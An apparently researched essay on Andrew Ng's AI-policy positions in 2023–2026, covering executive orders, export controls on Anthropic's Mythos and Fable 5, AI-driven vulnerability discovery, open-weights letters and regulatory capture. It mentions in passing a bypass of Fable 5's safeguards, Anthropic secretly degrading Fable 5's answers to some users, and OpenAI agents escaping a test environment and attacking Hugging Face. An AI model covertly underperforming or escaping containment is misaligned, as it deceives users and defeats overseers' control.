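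In a letter that week, *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) called the order "a reasonable compromise", though he considered it a close call. He accepted that Mythos was a significant advance and that attackers, including well-resourced states, might exploit flaws before defenders could patch them. He considered this a "legitimate risk", unlike the extinction scenarios he had argued against for years. He liked the order's defensive measures and the fact that companies would share their models voluntarily. He also warned that a real danger would give lobbyists a better argument for excessive rules. As an example of excessive regulation, he cited the American states that require hundreds of hours of training for professional hair braiders.

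Free-market critics were more suspicious. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order a mistake in remarks that Transformer collected. He said it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime" and objected to the secrecy. Dave Kasten, another AI policy specialist quoted there, agreed with Ng that the review period was reasonable but noted that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew it existed.

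The 2023 order might have closed that gap, because it required companies to report on training in progress. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that when the Trump administration discarded the order, it also discarded a system for collecting red-team results, which was meant to reveal the kind of danger the administration now faced. This counts against Ng's opposition to the 2023 reports, although they would have covered Mythos only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations. Outsiders suspect that it did, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

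### The export controls of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports to restrict Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, to the public. According to Just Security, the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. The government believed someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market posed similar risks.

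The controls did not last long. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let a small group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the directive on 30 June. Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request.

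Many critics considered this effectively a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, called the new arrangement "an ad hoc licensing regime". He quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's terms for lifting the controls, under which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The June order gave nobody the power to demand these things, and the Commerce Department could have acted without it. Still, a company deciding whether to volunteer its next model now knows that it may face similar controls if the government is unhappy.

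Ng (2026) wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that Anthropic had not built anything like a bomb and that export controls on Fable 5 were inappropriate. He predicted that other countries, having seen Washington cut off their access overnight, would invest in alternatives, much as China sped up its chip industry after American restrictions. The controls also hurt the cyber defenders he wanted to help. Chatham House notes that the controls shut out defenders in allied countries, and that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it.

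In the same letter, Ng said Anthropic's own limits on using Fable 5 for hacking and bioweapons seemed well justified, though he objected to its limits on AI research. So he accepts that some safeguards belong in the model, at least when the developer chooses them.

### Did Ng depart from his rule?

On its face, the June order does what Ng told the Senate was ill-advised, because it singles out models for their capabilities and has officials examine them before release. He can fairly reply that his rule concerned regulation, and that a voluntary scheme is not regulation. That was only part of his reasoning, as he also weighed the danger against the burden on developers and concluded that the order was proportionate.

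Ng had applied a similar test of proportion in 2023, when he told senators that careful study of how someone might make a bioweapon could support "reasonable regulations to choke off paths to this outcome". His later appeal to proportion was therefore consistent with his earlier view, rather than an excuse invented for an order that people sympathetic to his position had helped to soften. But his judgment of the order depended little on the distinction between applications and technology.

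This makes his case against the 2023 order weaker than it looked. If the test is proportion, a compulsory duty on models could also pass, provided the danger is serious and the paperwork light. Mowshowitz defended the 2023 reports on almost the same grounds. Ng would have to argue that the danger was too small in 2023 or that the duties would have grown. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that regulating models is a mistake in principle. A compulsory rule with published criteria might have served developers better in June 2026 than a voluntary scheme backed by an unpredictable Commerce Department.

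### Do defenders gain from easier bug-finding?

Ng's view of Mythos relies on a claim about cybersecurity that he has changed since 2023. That year he wrote that if vulnerabilities become easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender". His evidence was open-source software, which anyone can inspect and whose developers patch flaws quickly. He made an exception for unequal opponents, such as a state attacking a regional bank. In June 2026 he still expected defenders to win, but only "over the long term", and he thought governments should shorten the dangerous period before then. The order's offer of defensive tools to community banks and rural hospitals fits his 2023 exception.

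Vulnerabilities have become easier to find. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that one public tracker had counted 97,664 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck credited AI with most of the increase.

Fixing flaws is slower than finding them, at least in open-source software. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between early September and early November, Anthropic's total findings grew by nearly 12,000 and the fixes by 15.

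These figures make the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%, because it included every fix maintainers had released, whether or not they had replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Many of the unfixed findings may also be false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

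False alarms still take time to check, and human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. AI has so far been less help with repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious vulnerabilities under varying conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the software behaved.

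Large companies have coped better than open-source maintainers. Microsoft released fixes for 1,415 flaws in October, compared with about 100 a month before June, according to figures from the security group Cisco Talos in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Attackers had already exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws. Ng used open source as an example of how quickly defenders patch, but its maintainers, many of them volunteers, have struggled most in 2026, so the example now partly counts against his argument.

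For defenders, though, the most important count is how many flaws attackers use. VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4% or so, which means that if the number of flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. Other counts of exploited flaws have grown more slowly. Hinton reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose 37% in a year, while published vulnerabilities rose 105%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be about two-thirds higher than the year before. The Next Web, in a count from before September, found almost no change in the number exploited within a month of publication. VulnCheck knew of only two exploited flaws among 442 that Anthropic had found.

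Attackers have also become faster. A Recorded Future adviser told Carrier Management that the average time to exploit a vulnerability had fallen in a year from 72 hours to 24. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which reveals the flaw that the patch repairs. In one case an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and six groups were exploiting it within a week of its disclosure. This complicates Ng's argument, which treats patching as the defender's advantage, because a patch protects customers who install it at once but can help attackers target those who don't.

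The case for his long-run claim is still good. Talos observes that AI is mostly finding familiar kinds of flaws in decades of old code, and expects discoveries to fall once AI has worked through the backlog and developers use it to check new code before release. Discoveries of an earlier class of flaws, in how programs format text, followed this pattern, rising from 2000 to 2005 and then declining. If discoveries of today's flaws rise for as long, they will peak around 2031.

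The evidence so far contradicts the unqualified claim of 2023 and is compatible with the revised one, which nobody can yet test. The revision also matters for regulation, because if attackers have an advantage for several years, delaying the release of a powerful bug-finding model gives defenders useful time, and only a rule or agreement about the model can produce that delay. Because repairs are slow, a delay of a few weeks is less useful than it sounds, but an immediate open release is also more dangerous.

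### Ng on preemption

Ng's distinction also shaped his view of which level of government should regulate AI. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would preempt, or override, certain state laws. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) supported the proposal because one state's bad law could hold back AI development in all fifty. This concern is serious because a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state.

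As Ng describes the plan, states would keep control over zoning, the enforcement of general consumer-protection laws and their own use of AI, but could not limit AI development. He ended the letter by urging support for limits on harmful applications. But a state's power over its own agencies' use of AI is much narrower than a power to govern everyone's use. A state law written specifically for AI lending software is the sort of rule Ng says he wants, but it is unclear from his summary whether the plan would allow it.

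The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, comes closer to Ng's distinction between models and applications. According to Transformer, it would block state laws on the "development" of models for three years but allow state laws on their "deployment". Critics said this might also remove some protections for children. Their worry is understandable, because a law against chatbots that encourage self-harm concerns deployment, but a developer may have to change the model's training to comply.

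The bill would also combine the preemption Ng wants with requirements of a kind he has usually rejected. In return for overriding the states, it would require frontier developers to publish safety information and hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe are adequate.

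## Ng and the campaign for open-source AI

Ng's opposition to rules on models is partly a defence of developers who give their models away. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot supervise users or stop them from removing safeguards. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that the developer cannot take the weights back either. Even if the files are deleted from a site like Hugging Face, anyone with a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator.

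Reporting rules are the easiest for open-weight developers to comply with, because they can describe their training as well as anyone else can. A licensing authority would want to know how a developer planned to prevent misuse after release, and with open weights there may be no good answer. Liability could be worse for these developers. A company that keeps its weights private can limit its legal exposure by watching for abuse and closing accounts, but an open-weight developer might have to pay for damage that a stranger causes with an altered copy, so its lawyers would probably advise against releasing the model.

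Small teams also find fixed costs harder to bear. If lawyers, testers and auditors cost $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% for one that earns $5 million.

Yet the fact that a released model cannot be recalled is also the main reason to regulate its release. NTIA's *Recommendations* notes that restrictions work best before any open model has the capability being restricted. The disagreement is therefore about whether a given model is dangerous enough to justify the burden of regulation.

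### From Mozilla's statement to the Commerce Department's review

On 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed the order, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a letter that eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The *Joint Statement* granted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Ng signed it as a representative of AI Fund. Other signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot.

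The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objected more strongly to the order. Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal and policy officer, recalled in the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026) that the order drew the firm into policy work. He disliked the compute threshold and what he saw as a new official scepticism about open source. The firm sent Biden a letter within days. Its signers included the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify, according to the newspaper Press Herald. The letter claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its answers. Martin Casado, the a16z partner who later attended the Senate forum with Ng, has since admitted that the claim was false.

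In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) wrote that he had urged business and government leaders at World Economic Forum and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings in San Francisco that November not to outlaw open-source software or stifle its development. He praised France and Germany for objecting that week to the duties on foundation models in the draft EU AI Act. He also described a faction in Washington that wanted to slow open source to keep it from America's adversaries. Ng said he too would hate to see open source used in unjust wars, but thought that AI's benefits far outweighed such uses.

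That argument works for most technologies, but it is weaker if a single misuse could kill millions of people, because many good uses would not make up for it. His point about other countries is stronger. The United States had much of the world's AI talent, so barriers to open source would make it harder for other countries to catch up, and few governments had reason to want that.

The order had told the Commerce Department to study open weights, not to restrict them. NTIA asked for the public's views in February 2024 and received 332 comments. A comment published by Stanford HAI (2024) urged the agency to consider marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older tools such as search engines. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised a joint letter asking for "great caution" in regulating open models.

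NTIA used the marginal-risk test in its July 2024 report, which it produced under the executive order that much of the campaign had attacked. The result was good for the campaign: NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on model weights were appropriate then or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor specific risks, set thresholds for action and keep the option of restricting future models.

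### Which letters did Ng sign?

Ng's signature appears on fewer of the movement's letters than his prominence would suggest. He signed Mozilla's statement, but he is not on Meta's July 2023 list of supporters of its open approach, which includes both founders of a16z (Meta, 2023). Press Herald did not name him among the signers of a16z's letter to Biden, though he told the paper that the order could affect open source. In 2024 he publicly opposed California's SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models. He is not, however, among the 228 people listed on an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which Newsom did.

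Ng's known contribution is public advocacy through newsletters, interviews, conference talks and the Senate forum. He has also mentioned conversations with senior officials, but federal law requires lobbyist registration mainly from people whose employers or clients pay them to make such contacts regularly. Andreessen Horowitz has registered lobbyists as well as its own policy staff.

### The charge of regulatory capture

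Regulatory capture happens when established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. In his statement to the Senate forum, quoted by Constantin, Ng accused large companies of hyping fear to get regulations that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers. He told Press Herald that fear of extinction gave governments cover to regulate, and that he regretted not pushing back harder. In September 2026 he said the industry was again stoking such fears for publicity and to influence regulation.

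The companies' behaviour in 2023 made the charge plausible. Executives at OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic compared AI's dangers to those of pandemics or nuclear weapons while saying they welcomed regulation. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, supported licensing by an independent government body. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) explained why licensing worries people with no stake in the incumbents' success. A newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the leading models, and the licensing board would decide who could have the most powerful technology. Staff at the licensed companies would have the full models, while everyone else would have only a restricted service.

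Ng's best recent evidence is Anthropic's treatment of researchers who used Claude Fable 5. As he recounts in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the company restricted developers' use of the model to build competing language models. At first it secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to users it detected doing this. After a backlash it agreed to tell them, but it kept the restriction. Ng compared this to Microsoft forbidding customers to write rival software with its tools, and concluded that Anthropic had used safety arguments to hinder competitors.

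The secrecy is especially hard to defend because researchers might have relied on results that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. The restriction also did not apply equally to Anthropic, which was writing 80% of its code with its own Claude Code, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. A company that feared faster AI research could sincerely want to keep this ability from others, but then it should also worry about its own use. The episode is not regulatory capture, since no government imposed the restriction, but it shows that a safety policy can suit a company's commercial interests, so it is reasonable to look closely at the laws that company wants.

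### People who warned without a company to protect

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, replied to Ng on social media in October 2023. Hinton had left Google that year, and he said he did so to speak freely about the threat AI posed to humanity. He offered this as evidence against the idea of a Big Tech conspiracy.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same reply at greater length in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 72% wanted safety research to have more priority.

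Alexander also points out that some company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a long discussion of the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he did not work in the technology industry. Other people have risked money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

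This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear of extinction. It doesn't show that the fear is justified, since researchers can share a mistake, and it has little bearing on the rules companies have proposed. In his November 2023 letter, Ng said that some nonprofits and individuals, as well as companies, were exaggerating the risks.

Alexander's evidence is about motives, but a company can gain from a rule it sincerely supports. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they removed legal competition. An AI company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Its leaders may believe that a licence will prevent a disaster, and the licence may also keep out a cheaper rival. Neither their sincerity nor their profit shows whether the rule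 is fair or the danger is real. It is more useful to ask whether the rule reduces a real risk and whether a less restrictive one would reduce it just as much.

### The open letter of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model close in ability to the best American ones. US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. This was a fairly direct test of Ng's view that large laboratories oppose open source. If he was right, the leading closed laboratories should have welcomed a ban.

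Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Axios noted that closed laboratories stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of such models, and that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, thought this could lead to regulatory capture.

Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter urging the government not to restrict open weights prematurely. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that the letter began with about 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and a16z. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon, Mozilla and SpaceX, which owns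 xAI. AI Fund, DeepLearning.AI and Coursera are not on the list.

The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would leave the country with a few points of failure.

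Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identified Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter. Amodei explained why in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it might help attackers more in biology, because they could quickly make a virus that would take years to defend against. The letter's signers asserted that open models broaden defensive capability and let many people develop safeguards, but offered little evidence beyond the history of open-source software. They did not directly compare the benefits to defenders with the benefits to attackers.

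Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic's business, he said, but it would not stop criminals or China's army. He proposed three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, or training on a competitor's outputs.
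- The law should require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models from startups and universities exempt.

Amodei's opposition to the ban counts against the crudest version of Ng's charge, since a company that wanted only protection would have supported it. The exemption also answers much of Ng's concern about small developers. But mandatory tests could come close to a ban. If regulators test what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards, a very capable open model may fail tests that an equally capable closed model passes. That could be the right result if the danger is real, but Anthropic would gain from it, so it matters a great deal who designs the tests.

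Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, but they gave up little by doing so. It did not oblige anyone to release a model, and both companies still depend on selling access to closed ones. OpenAI had been warning Washington about distillation, yet the letter it signed defended distillation as a common and useful technique while condemning unlawful copying. Microsoft, which had supported licensing three years earlier, published the letter. Such companies seem to decide case by case which rules would suit them.

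Their employees do not always take the same view. On 28 July, 1,324 people at AI companies published a separate letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The Internet Governance Project (2026) called Anthropic's position incoherent because any global slowdown would need cooperation from China, which Anthropic wants to deny chips. Amodei answers that limited cooperation is possible where China's own interests require it, as with preventing biological weapons.

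### Commercial interests, including Ng's

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that widely available models bring Nvidia more chip customers, and that companies like Replit, which build products on other firms' models, can get open ones more cheaply. She suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a16z describes itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to go public. LeCun, who dismisses the extinction risk, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

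Ng has a commercial interest in the debate. AI Fund's startups can make products more cheaply with free models and would be among the first to bear the cost of new rules. DeepLearning.AI and Coursera, whose board Ng has chaired, gain when more people can build with AI, because demand for courses grows. His November 2023 letter defending open source also advertised a DeepLearning.AI course made with WhyLabs, and Ng disclosed that WhyLabs was in AI Fund's portfolio.

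Ng also had an interest on the other side, because he sat on the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon appointed him a director in April 2024, and shareholders re-elected him in 2025. He has therefore criticised a business whose success would benefit a company he helped to oversee, which makes it harder to explain his views by money alone. If selling AI is a reason to discount Amodei's warnings, it is also a reason to discount Ng's reassurances. The alternative is to judge both men by their arguments.

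### Where Ng's allies disagree with him

Supporters of open-source AI want quite different laws. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) welcomed much of the 2023 order, including the Commerce Department's review, and asked for privacy legislation and stronger action against monopolies. Ben Horowitz of a16z told Axios (2024) that parts of the same order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Ng agreed with a16z about the compute threshold, but his call for new transparency duties on large platforms was closer to Mozilla's approach.

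Andreessen Horowitz also wants the law to govern uses of AI, though it relies more than Ng does on existing laws. On the firm's podcast in January 2026, Casado said that rules on development might be justified if someone demonstrated a danger that ordinary computer systems do not pose, such as a system nobody could contain. He thought nobody had demonstrated one. Six months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which is at least a partial example of such a danger.

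### Did the campaign change federal policy?

The clearest evidence of the campaign's influence is the Commerce Department's review. NTIA said it based its report largely on input from the public and experts, and it adopted the marginal-risk test that several supporters of open models had recommended. This does not show that Ng himself had much effect, since the test came from other researchers and he was one voice among hundreds.

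Later changes are harder to credit to the campaign. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) describe a dramatic shift from "pause AI" to winning a race, and note that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put open source at its centre. But they worked for a firm that had campaigned for this, and they also credit China's rapid progress. The 2024 election mattered at least as much. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Trump planned to scale back the Biden order, and he revoked it the next month.

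By 2026 the administration was making parts of the campaign's argument itself. Sacks was alleging regulatory capture, and the June 2026 order stated that it did not require a licence to publish a model. In July, TechRadar quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as supporting "open-source AI and the innovation it unlocks". Bessent added that open source was "not open season on American IP", so his support did not extend to Chinese models that he believed companies had built by copying American ones.
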